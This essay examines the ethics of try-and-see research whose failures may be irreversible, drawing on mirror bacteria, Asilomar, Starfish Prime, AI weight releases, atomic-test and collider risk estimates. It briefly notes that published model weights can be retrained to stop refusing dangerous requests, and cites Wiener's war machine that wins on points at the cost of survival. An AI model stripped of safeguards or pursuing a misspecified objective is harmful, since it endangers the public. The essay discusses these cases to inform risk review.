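# The ethics of trial-and-error research when failure may be irreversible

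## What "try it and see" research is and what it takes for granted

Trial-and-error research means attempting something, observing what goes wrong and correcting it in the next attempt. Much of engineering, medicine and computing developed this way, and for most purposes the method needs no defense. An ethical problem arises when a failure might be permanent, because there may be no chance to try again, or no one alive to do so.

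Checkers programs are an ordinary example of trial and error succeeding. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described programs that kept a record of their past games. From time to time, such a program stopped playing and recalculated how much weight to give each feature of a position, such as the mobility of the pieces, looking for the weights that best distinguished its won games from its lost ones. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. It was still clumsy in the endgame because it used one strategy throughout the game, and Wiener suggested fixing this with a separate round of learning for positions with few pieces left. Losing a game of checkers does almost no harm, so the program could lose as often as it needed to.

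Some synthetic biologists have proposed making mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth mostly uses one of the two. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule in the opposite form. The US National Science Foundation awarded three million dollars in 2019 to researchers pursuing mirrored life, and recipients of that grant have since warned against it, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid et al., 2024), more than 30 scientists from ten countries wrote that nobody should create such organisms without compelling evidence that they are safe. Kate Adamala, who once worked toward mirror cells, now fears irreversible ecological damage and loss of life, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror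 Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* warns that antibodies and antibiotics might not work against a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses and protists that normally prey on bacteria might not detect it, so it could multiply through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop it. The article estimates that building one is 10 to 30 years away. It also reports the dissent of David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, who argues that short mirror-image peptides have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness. He may be right, but the direct way to find out would be to build a mirror bacterium and see what it does, which is the experiment in dispute. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is therefore offering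 grants for indirect evidence that researchers can gather without making the organism, such as how immune systems respond to mirror molecules.

### Three assumptions behind learning from error

The checkers program could learn by losing because someone or something noticed the error, the error stayed limited, and someone could still correct it. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

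People don't always notice a failure promptly. Every game of checkers ends with a result, but Wiener also imagined a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. The machinery works perfectly, and the owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The delay could be worse with a mirror organism, which the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned in *Mirror Life* could fall outside what existing public-health tools can detect.

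Trial and error assumes that each mistake does limited damage, as when a bad move at checkers spoils only one game. That assumption fails for errors that copy themselves. For this reason, the Board rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of a self-replicating mirror organism as extraordinarily high, although the chemistry is the same.

Correcting a machine takes information as well as the power to intervene. Wiener compared the controller of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he has no sense of where his limbs are. An off switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it. Wiener also considered a learning machine for "push-button war". He observed that it could not be trained on real wars, because fighting enough of them for it to learn from "would probably see humanity already wiped out".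 Its designers would have to use war games instead, and the outcome would depend on the scoring rules. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

### What counts as a try-and-see experiment

A try-and-see experiment is a trial that researchers run mainly to find out what happens, intending to correct any errors afterwards. It differs from confirming a known result, where researchers repeat a published experiment by the same method and at the same scale. They can then use the earlier outcome as a guide, including the fact that the experiment did not destroy the first laboratory.

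Deploying a product has a different purpose from "try it and see" research. The developer believes it already knows well enough what the product does and releases it for people to use, so any learning is a by-product. In practice the two overlap. Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) describes engineered bacteria that might one day live in concrete and sense and repair cracks. The first real wall to contain them would be both a test and a release. A reviewer does better to ask what the people in charge do not yet know than to rely on the project's label.

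It can also be unclear where the experiment begins. A mirror ribosome, the mirrored form of the structure that assembles proteins in a cell, could not infect anybody, but it would be a milestone on the way to a mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that nobody should draw the line for research just before the final bad outcome, because even a small step across it would put everyone at risk. Other scientists think the ribosome is a useful tool that is still far from a working cell. Under either position, the reviewer has to consider what a step makes possible as well as what could go wrong during the experiment itself.

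### Expected value in one small sum

The usual tool for weighing uncertain results is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the products. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of gaining $10 million and a 10% chance of losing $20 million. In millions, its expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

A laboratory that can afford many such trials should run them, since over time it will gain about $7 million per trial.

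Now let one failure in a hundred be a permanent disaster, which somebody prices at $10 billion. The chance of disaster on any one run is 0.1%, and the sum becomes

0.9 × 10 − 0.099 × 20 − 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ −3.

The trial now has an expected loss, although 999 runs in 1,000 would look exactly as they did before. If the disaster happens only once in 10,000 runs, the expected result is again a gain, of about $6 million. Whether the trial is worth running therefore depends on a probability that nobody has measured, and repeating the trial until the disaster happens is not an acceptable way to measure it.

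Another difficulty is that expected value is an average, and the case for following an average is strongest when many more trials will follow. A laboratory can make up a $20 million loss from later gains, but not a loss that ends the series. Expected value still helps a reviewer, if only because calculating it requires someone to write down the small probability.

### A short history of the worry

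Wiener's article, which grew out of a lecture he gave in December 1959, argued against the belief that people can always step in because they built the machine. He agreed that they can in principle, but said the machine may finish its task long before they understand what it did. If its action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", then its makers had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. This standard is hard to meet because engineers seldom have that kind of certainty about a design before they run it, and they usually get it by running the design.

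Biologists faced the same difficulty in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria, often *E. coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and can swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The pause was to last until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The eleven signatories, several of whom were doing recombinant work themselves, conceded that they were acting on "potential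 rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile science.

About 150 people met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported the group's conclusion that most of the work should go ahead, with containment (physical and biological barriers) matched to the estimated risk. The four levels of containment ranged from ordinary clinical-laboratory practice, with no eating or smoking at the bench, to air locks, showers and filtered or incinerated exhaust. Riskier work also required bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory, and investigators had to test that weakness before relying on it. Safeguards would be stricter at first and change as researchers learned more.

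Some experiments had to wait altogether, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of culture where the recombinant DNA could make a harmful product. Trial and error assumes that mistakes will be noticed and will stay small. Asilomar's participants tried to make both assumptions true, using health checks on staff to detect infections, and barriers and weakened microbes to limit the effects of a mistake. They admitted that little was known about how well laboratory strains survive outside the laboratory, and the statement gave that research high priority.

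Erwin Chargaff, a Columbia biochemist, was not reassured. In 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health was drawing up guidelines for the work, he sent a protest to the journal *Science*, which he later reprinted in *Heraclitean Fire* (Chargaff, 1978). He warned of "the awesome irreversibility of what is being contemplated" and argued that people can stop splitting the atom or visiting the moon, but "you cannot recall a new form of life". He expected containment to leak and weakened strains to exchange genes with the bacteria that normally live in the gut. He thought the worst part was that people would probably never trace the damage.

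Chargaff also objected that advocates of the research had written nearly all the rules, while the burden would fall on generations not yet born. He wanted a ban on bacterial hosts native to humans, a licensing authority that truly represented the population, and eventually a single site for all such research. His argument that the effects would be permanent was much stronger than his argument that they would be harmful, which rested on a textbook remark that harmless gut bacteria may occasionally turn virulent and on a long list of things nobody understood. Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, was just as sure that the technique was safe, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

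The feared epidemic never came. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) reports innumerable recombinant DNA experiments since 1975 without hazardous repercussions. In later disputes, people who want to proceed cite Asilomar as a case of fears that came to nothing, while people who want restraint cite it because the scientists stopped first and built safeguards. Nobody knows what would have happened without the safeguards, so the record does not show which side is right.

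After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The 1975 agreement at Asilomar had allowed research to proceed behind suitable barriers. In *Risks of mirror bacteria*, the J. Craig Venter Institute stated that it could think of no containment strategy or beneficial use that would offset the danger of mirror bacteria.

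### The questions for a reviewer

Gain-of-function research raises the problem in a less hypothetical form. It gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the disputed kind makes pathogens more harmful or more transmissible to study them. An accident in that work could release a pathogen that does not occur in nature.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, which then do the same. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained in Nautilus that such a system could not foresee its successors' actions in detail, because if it could, it would already be as smart as they are.

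Anyone judging an experiment of this sort needs answers to the following questions. The order matters because a plain "yes" to the first makes the rest much less important.

1. Could anybody undo the worst outcome, and at what cost?
2. How likely is that outcome, given that it has never happened?
3. Is it better to run the experiment now, to wait, or to try something smaller first?
4. Can the researchers design the trial so that it fails safely?
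5. Who is exposed, have they agreed to it, and who has the right to decide?
6. With those answers in hand, do the benefits justify the experiment, and on what conditions?

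## Establish whether the bad outcome could be undone

An irreversible outcome is a change that nobody can undo, or that would take more resources to undo than anyone could or would commit. A reviewer's first task is to determine whether an experiment's worst outcome would be irreversible.

Scientists often call a change irreversible without saying what they mean. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) examined 91 articles that relied on the idea of irreversibility or reversibility, and about three quarters of them defined neither. Some articles used "irreversible" for a final loss, such as extinction, and others for a change that would not reverse within a period people care about but might do so later.

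### Kinds of irreversibility

Some changes are physically impossible to reverse. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) compares the death of one animal with the death of the last breeding pair. Other members of the species make up for the first loss, but the second destroys the genetic information needed to produce more.

Other changes can be reversed only at ruinous cost. A government that regrets building a dam can demolish it, but by then sediment will have covered the valley floor and the banks may have slid into the reservoir, so different plants and animals will move in. Restoring the old valley would mean replacing the ground as well as removing the dam. Fisher and Krutilla credit an earlier economist, Weisbrod, with the point that extra care is justified even when restoration is technically possible, if it would take too much money or time.

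A change may also reverse too late for the people it harmed. A clear-cut forest can take centuries to return to anything like its former state, too long to help someone who made a living in it. Any claim that an effect is reversible should therefore include how long the reversal would take. Buhr and colleagues mention two influential studies of climate tipping points that distinguish a "political" horizon of less than 100 years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Damage that heals in 500 years would count as permanent only on the political horizon.

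Money can compensate for some losses without replacing what was lost, so a promise of compensation does not make an accident reversible, even if compensation would be owed. If an original painting burns, the museum can collect the insurance and hang a copy that few visitors could tell from the original. Collectors would still pay far less for the copy, and Fisher and Krutilla think some people value untouched wilderness in the same way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) that even when somebody can do something to repair a loss, outsiders may never know whether it is enough.

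Calling something irreversible sometimes only describes it and sometimes also judges it. *The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and examines what each applies to and whether it includes a judgement. Mixing milk into coffee is irreversible as a matter of physics, and saying so does not imply that the result is bad. Whether an injury or a bad investment is irreversible can depend on which treatments exist or what a buyer would pay. An applicant who promises that an effect is reversible should be able to say who would reverse it, how long that would take and who would pay.

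### If every act is irreversible, why single some out?

Sunstein concedes in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time flows. No action can be undone in that sense, so it cannot be used to distinguish dangerous experiments from harmless ones.

Fisher and Krutilla reply that people can correct the effects of only some decisions. A manufacturer who produces too much this month cannot unmake the goods, but he can sell them later and produce less next month, with almost no loss. If he builds too large a factory, he loses more because he cannot easily recover the money, but this hardly affects the wider economy.

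A government could either preserve the geysers in Yellowstone National Park or use the hot water underground to generate electricity. If it preserves them, a later government can still change the law and drill. If it drills, the underground pressure eventually falls, the geysers stop, and nobody can bring them back. Nobody can change the past in either case, but only drilling takes a valuable choice away from later governments.

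Permanently losing a choice matters only if the choice was valuable. The health workers who eradicated smallpox from the wild hoped the change would be permanent, and hardly anyone wishes the disease were still spreading. Refusing an experiment can also permanently remove choices, as when patients die waiting for a treatment.

A harm's permanence is also different from its size. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein treats the two as separate grounds for precaution. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, he wants them to pay something now to stay able to prevent it later. When an outcome could be catastrophic, he wants special precautions against the worst case. A city can rebuild after a catastrophic flood, while the extinction of an obscure beetle is permanent but may do little damage. A reviewer should record both how long the harm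 would last and how large it would be.

### A working test

Four questions about the worst outcome will usually show whether anyone could undo it.

1. Does the effect persist or copy itself without further human help? A spilled solvent thins out, whereas a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, becomes more common.
2. Would somebody detect it before it spread? This depends on whether a detector exists and whether anyone is using it in the right place.
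3. Could anybody recall it? A carmaker can call back a faulty model because it knows roughly where the cars are, and because the cars do not breed.
4. Would the people who must respond still be able to? Accident plans tend to assume working hospitals, electricity and government, and some accidents would damage all of these.

An experiment need not satisfy every criterion. An effect that soon fades may be tolerable even if nobody can reverse it. Early detection is of little use unless someone can then act on it. The most worrying effects are those that multiply and that nobody can reverse, because the problem grows every day.

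### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The military wanted to find out what an explosion at that height would do, including how it would affect radar, communications and the belts of charged particles that surround the Earth.

The explosion released huge numbers of fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in an artificial radiation belt. The belt was stronger and lasted longer than the planners had predicted. It damaged the solar cells and electronics of satellites passing through it, and several failed over the following months, including Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, and Telstar 1, a communications satellite that the United States had launched the day after the explosion. The explosion's electromagnetic pulse also put out streetlights in Hawaii,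 some 1,400 kilometres away.

The effect persisted for years but did not copy itself. Instruments on satellites quickly detected the new radiation, but operators could not remove the electrons and had to wait for them to leak out of the belt. The people who had to respond were safe on the ground. Telstar's engineers got their satellite working again for some weeks in early 1963 before it failed permanently. The belt decayed, and other satellites replaced those that had failed. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

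Starfish Prime therefore could not be recalled, but its effects did not matter for long. This was due more to physics than to planning. The planners had misjudged how long the belt would last, and if trapped electrons took centuries to escape, they would have learned that, too, only after the explosion. The harm was also limited because few satellites were in orbit in 1962. There are now many thousands, so the same explosion would do far more damage, even though the belt would fade just as before.

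### Publishing a model's weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A developer can keep them on its own computers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download. Publishing them lets outside researchers study the model and lets users adapt it without asking permission.

People can copy a file of model weights at almost no cost, and the file never wears out, though ordinary models do not copy themselves. Harm is also harder to detect after the weights are published. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for misuse and close accounts, but it cannot see what other people do with the model on their own machines. They can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

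A developer has almost no chance of recalling a model's weights once the public can download them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests, but these could not remove copies that people had already saved.

No disaster followed, and the people who would have had to respond to one were still able to do so. Defenders can use published weights as well as attackers can, and an old model matters much less as better ones appear. So the release can't be undone, but most of its effects may be reversible. Fisher and Krutilla drew the same distinction between undoing a decision and repairing its consequences. This reassurance would no longer apply if a model gave many people the means to do something irreversible themselves, such as starting a pandemic.

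The choice between publishing and withholding a model also resembles the one at Yellowstone. A developer can publish a withheld model later, but it can't withdraw one it has already published. This doesn't settle whether to publish, since withholding has drawbacks too. But the developer should finish testing for dangerous abilities before it publishes, because a bad result afterwards would come too late to change the decision.

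### Mirror bacteria

Adamala and colleagues, who warned against mirror bacteria in December 2024, had at first mostly doubted that the risk was serious. They describe their analysis as uncertain, but their answer to each of the four questions is worrying.

A mirror bacterium would copy itself if it found food. Much of what ordinary bacteria eat is left- or right-handed and might be useless to it. But many bacteria, including *E. coli*, grow well on nutrients that have no handedness, and such nutrients exist in many natural environments and possibly inside hosts. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply inside the body.

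Designers could make the organism depend on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory, but Adamala and colleagues argue that it might escape this dependence through evolution or human error. They say that several such dependences would make escape less likely but still possible. Even if the safeguard held, somebody else could remove it fairly easily or build a version without it. A reviewer therefore has to consider the published method as well as the organism, because a method is as hard to recall as a released file of model weights.

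Detection of mirror bacteria has advanced a little. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a proposal from researchers at the University of Strathclyde and Durham University to add fluorescent probes to a sample and measure which way the emitted light twists. This could reveal the handedness of the molecules inside. The researchers ran no tests for their paper and plan to begin with ordinary cells. They can do much of the work without making a mirror organism, which is a major advantage. But even a working detector would have to be used where and when the bacteria were present, and finding them would not remove them.

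The prospects for recalling mirror bacteria after they spread look much worse. Scientists might develop mirror antibiotics, resistant crops, or mirror versions of the viruses that attack bacteria. Adamala and colleagues expect these to protect some people and places but not to reverse a global spread, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems while the bacteria kept evolving. In the worst scenario they cannot rule out, lethal infections would strike a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Doctors, farmers and laboratory staff would then be fighting the outbreak while the bacteria infected them and damaged their food supply. Adamala and colleagues add that even an organism with a narrower range of hosts could do irreversible harm.

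"Confronting risks of mirror life" weighs the risks of mirror bacteria against fairly small benefits, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. It recommends banning research that aims to create mirror bacteria and taking steps to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. It recommends no new restrictions on work with individual mirror molecules.

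At a workshop held by the US National Academies, some speakers questioned parts of this case. They said that natural barriers may limit progress toward a self-replicating mirror organism, that much about the subject remains uncertain, and that it is too early to choose measures for reducing the risk. If the organism is hard to build, a disaster is less likely but no easier to undo. The biochemist David Perrin's argument that immune systems might respond after all is more relevant here, because an infection that the body can clear would not require removing the organism from everywhere it had spread.

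As of July 2026, no group was known to be actively trying to make a mirror organism, according to BBC Science Focus. The EU, China and the United States had funded such projects in the past. Some of the parts already exist, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material.

That same month, a new US policy barred federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, explicitly including the creation of mirror organisms (Clemson University, 2026). The policy, ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), also requires federally funded research abroad to follow US standards. But CITI Program, a provider of research-ethics training, notes that the policy limits federal funding and is not a general ban on private work.

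*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting now on laws and treaties, which take a long time, and treating countermeasures only as limited backups. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, prefers a few clear, narrow prohibitions to sweeping global frameworks (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). These proposals are compatible, since a treaty could consist of one narrow prohibition. If countermeasures are as weak as Adamala and colleagues expect, the prohibition has to take effect before the first living mirror cell exists.

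### When nobody knows whether the damage would last

It is often uncertain whether a bad outcome could be undone. The economist Karl-Göran Mäler modelled this situation in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (2002). In his model, someone decides how far to develop a natural resource now and can decide again later, after learning more. The development turns out to be irreversible with probability *p*. Mäler proved that the best amount to develop now is at most what it would be if the development were certainly reversible, and at least what it would be if it were certainly irreversible. The best amount falls as *p* rises.

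A small example shows how this works. Suppose a company can plant *x* fields of a new engineered grass, with a benefit in thousands of dollars of 8*x* − *x*². Next year it will learn whether the grass is a harmful weed, which is as likely as not. If it is a weed, the company may be able to remove it at no cost. But with probability *p* nobody can remove it, and each field planted then does $12,000 of permanent damage. The expected damage is ½ × *p* × 12*x*, or 6*px*, so the company should maximize

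8*x* − *x*² − 6*px*,

which gives *x* = 4 − 3*p*.

If the company is certain it can remove the grass, it should plant four fields. If it is certain it can't, it should plant one, and if the chances are even, two and a half. The company can plant before it knows whether the grass is removable, but the more it doubts this, the fewer fields it should plant.

This advice depends on the damage being proportional to the number of fields. A grass that spreads by itself might do the same harm from one field as from four. If that permanent harm is $1 million however many fields the company plants, the expected damage is 500*p*, in thousands of dollars, while the benefit is at most 16. The company should plant all four fields if *p* is below 3.2% and none if it is higher. Planting one field would give up most of the benefit without reducing the expected damage, so a smaller release of something that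 copies itself is not necessarily a cautious compromise.

Mäler also considered changes that people can reverse at a price. If every unit of restoration costs the same, the prospect of learning more can justify either a larger first step or a smaller one, depending on how large the step would otherwise have been. He suggests that this may be why serious scholars disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to cut greenhouse gas emissions further now. A reviewer who is told that repairing the damage would be expensive therefore needs an estimate of the expense before treating it as an argument for or against the experiment.

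When the estimates are too poor for such a calculation, someone still has to bear the burden of proof. For mirror organisms, Adamala and colleagues place it on those who want to proceed. That rule is sensible for something that could escape once and multiply until no one could remove it, but it would be excessive for a field of grass that a farmer can plough up.

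## Estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened

If nobody could undo an experiment's worst outcome, the reviewer next needs to estimate how likely it is. Insurers estimate the risk of a house fire from roughly how many houses burn down each year, so they can price a policy without knowing much about fire. Reviewers can't do this for a kind of disaster that has never happened, because there are no cases to count, and if the first one would also be the last, they can't wait for more data.

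### What a clean record proves

Suppose laboratories have run an experiment *n* times without a disaster, and each run has the same unknown probability *p* of causing one. The chance of *n* safe runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often rule out any value of *p* that would have given such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

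which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 safe runs it is still 1%, and getting it down to one in a million would take 3 million safe runs.

Small risks also accumulate. If each run has a 1% chance of permanent disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 runs is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. In 300 runs it is about 95%. A laboratory's record of 300 safe runs cannot rule out a 1% risk per run, so it cannot rule out a 95% chance of disaster in the next 300. Reviewers should therefore ask about the risk of the whole research programme, including replications by other laboratories, as well as the risk of the single run proposed.

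All this assumes that the trials are alike. If the next trial is larger or uses a hardier organism, the earlier trials are weaker evidence about its risk.

The record is also unreliable if the disaster would kill everyone, because people can only look back on a history they survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that nearly four billion years of life on Earth do not show that planet-destroying events are rare. Even if such events sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to ask would be on a planet that had escaped by luck.

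*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) includes a toy model of this effect, which is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose people would normally evolve on each of 200 planets, but a colossal volcanic eruption strikes half of them and cuts the chance of people ever appearing there to 1%. People then evolve on all 100 planets without an eruption and on about one of the others. Only about one population in 101 will find traces of an eruption in its past, although eruptions struck half the planets.

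Tegmark and Bostrom looked at objects whose destruction would not have affected us. If any other planet from Mercury to Neptune had turned into a black hole, astronomers would still be here to notice. That evidence does not help with a disaster that spreads at the speed of light, because it would destroy us as soon as we could see it. For such disasters, they used the Earth's formation date, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If these disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. They concluded that natural catastrophes sterilize a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

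Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, showed that the first version of this argument did not work for most catastrophes (Kent, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*). An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet, so the date a planet formed is not evidence of how often asteroids destroy planets. In a later version, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked him and used the date only for disasters that their other evidence does not cover. They also warned that their limit does not apply to disasters that only technology makes possible, such as an engineered microbe, because the conditions for them have never occurred in nature.

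Counting past cases works better for lesser failures, so estimates of the chance of a laboratory escape can start from recorded accidents. For the disaster itself, the reviewer usually has to rely on theory.

### Two calculations from Los Alamos

Before the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, some of the bomb's designers worried that its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released could then make more nuclei fuse, until the reaction had spread through the whole atmosphere.

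In a Los Alamos National Laboratory report of August 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller explained why a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated patch of air must gain more energy from fusion than it loses. The main loss is radiation from hot electrons, which escapes easily because air is transparent. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed that the nuclei react whenever they touch. They deliberately exaggerated the danger elsewhere in the calculation too, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

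They were less comfortable about the margin, which shrank at temperatures far above anything the planned bombs could produce. They also conceded that the air might burn in a more complicated way than they had modelled, and they called further work "highly desirable". The report came out a year after the test, so its reasoning may not be exactly what people relied on at the time.

Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the Manhattan Project, later recalled thinking it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, reported that he had decided to stop the test if the chance of catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

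The origin of that number is unclear. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, observed that the 1946 analysis contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. He asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had probably made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was much too large. The figure is therefore worthless as an estimate, though it may show what risk Compton was prepared to take with everyone's lives. A reviewer who receives a figure like this should ask how it was calculated.

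Eight years after the atmosphere report, designers at the same laboratory badly miscalculated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts that they had predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They had left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel, but it supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

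Capable physicists who knew the stakes were high made both calculations, so neither ability nor seriousness explains why one held up and the other failed. The calculations differed mainly in what they had to establish. Castle Bravo's designers needed the actual yield, so any reaction they overlooked would make their answer wrong. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed only to show that the gains could not exceed the losses, so they could overstate every gain to leave room for error. A reviewer should prefer this second kind of argument where one is available. It still offers no protection against a process that nobody has thought of, or one that nobody thinks is important, as happened with the lithium-7 reaction at Castle Bravo.

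### The particle colliders

Colliders accelerate particles to almost the speed of light and smash them together. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, first collided protons in 2009. Each time, some people feared that the machine would destroy the Earth.

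In 1999 Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the danger. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, examined whether a collision could create a black hole that swallowed the planet, or shift empty space into a more stable state that would spread outwards at the speed of light. It gave most attention to strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain an extra type of quark. A dangerous strangelet would absorb ordinary nuclei until it had converted the whole Earth into the same kind of matter.

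That could happen only if four conditions held: such matter is stable, very small lumps of it last, a collider can make them, and they have a negative charge, since positively charged lumps would repel nearby nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely, especially the last two. But physicists could not settle every point by theory and had no experimental record at RHIC's energies, so they looked for natural collisions of the same kind.

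They found them in cosmic rays, fast particles that constantly strike the Earth from space. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) gave the argument for the LHC as follows.

1. A cosmic-ray proton with an energy of at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts, striking a stationary proton, makes a collision at least as energetic as the LHC's.
2. Each square centimetre of the Earth receives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such rays per second. Over the planet's whole surface and 4.5 billion years, that comes to more than 3 × 10²² collisions.
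3. The LHC's two largest detectors should each see about 10¹⁷ collisions over their working lives. Nature has therefore already run about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth.
4. The Sun has 10,000 times the surface area, so it has been through about a billion such programmes. All the stars in the visible universe together have been through about 10³¹.
5. The Earth, the Sun and the other stars still exist, so these collisions are not dangerous.

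This is a good way to find a track record for an experiment that has none. It also largely avoids survivorship bias because it includes distant stars, and we would have been alive to notice if they had been destroyed.

However, there is a gap between the fourth step and the fifth. The LHC's two beams collide head-on, so whatever they create may move slowly, whereas a cosmic ray hits something at rest and the products fly on at enormous speed. A fast strangelet would probably break up before it could absorb anything, and a fast black hole might pass straight through the Earth. The survival of the Earth or the Moon might therefore be no evidence that a collider's slow products are safe.

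In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) used collisions between cosmic rays in space to put an upper limit on the risk from strangelets. Some cosmic rays meet nearly head-on, so any strangelets they made would move slowly. Gas clouds would sweep up these strangelets while forming stars, and the strangelets would then destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often collisions can make strangelets.

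Jaffe and colleagues noted that even this limit might not hold if a strangelet survived for more than a ten-millionth of a second and then decayed. It could last long enough to do damage next to a collider but decay far too soon to reach a star. They found such a strangelet implausible, and it probably is, but the "empirical" bound still depends on a theoretical judgement about how strangelets behave.

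### Kent's objection to the bounds

Dar and colleagues' main bound on the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth was 2 in 100 million over its planned ten years, which they called "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied this by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad if the expected deaths are the same. The most cautious of Jaffe and colleagues' bounds, 1 in 100,000, gave 60,000 expected deaths. The same calculation gives about 7,000 for the chance that Compton reportedly accepted, using the world population of 1945.

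Dar and colleagues also wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", but they overlooked how risk accumulates. At their upper bound, the risk is 2 in a billion per year. Over 500 million years, the expected number of disasters is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%.

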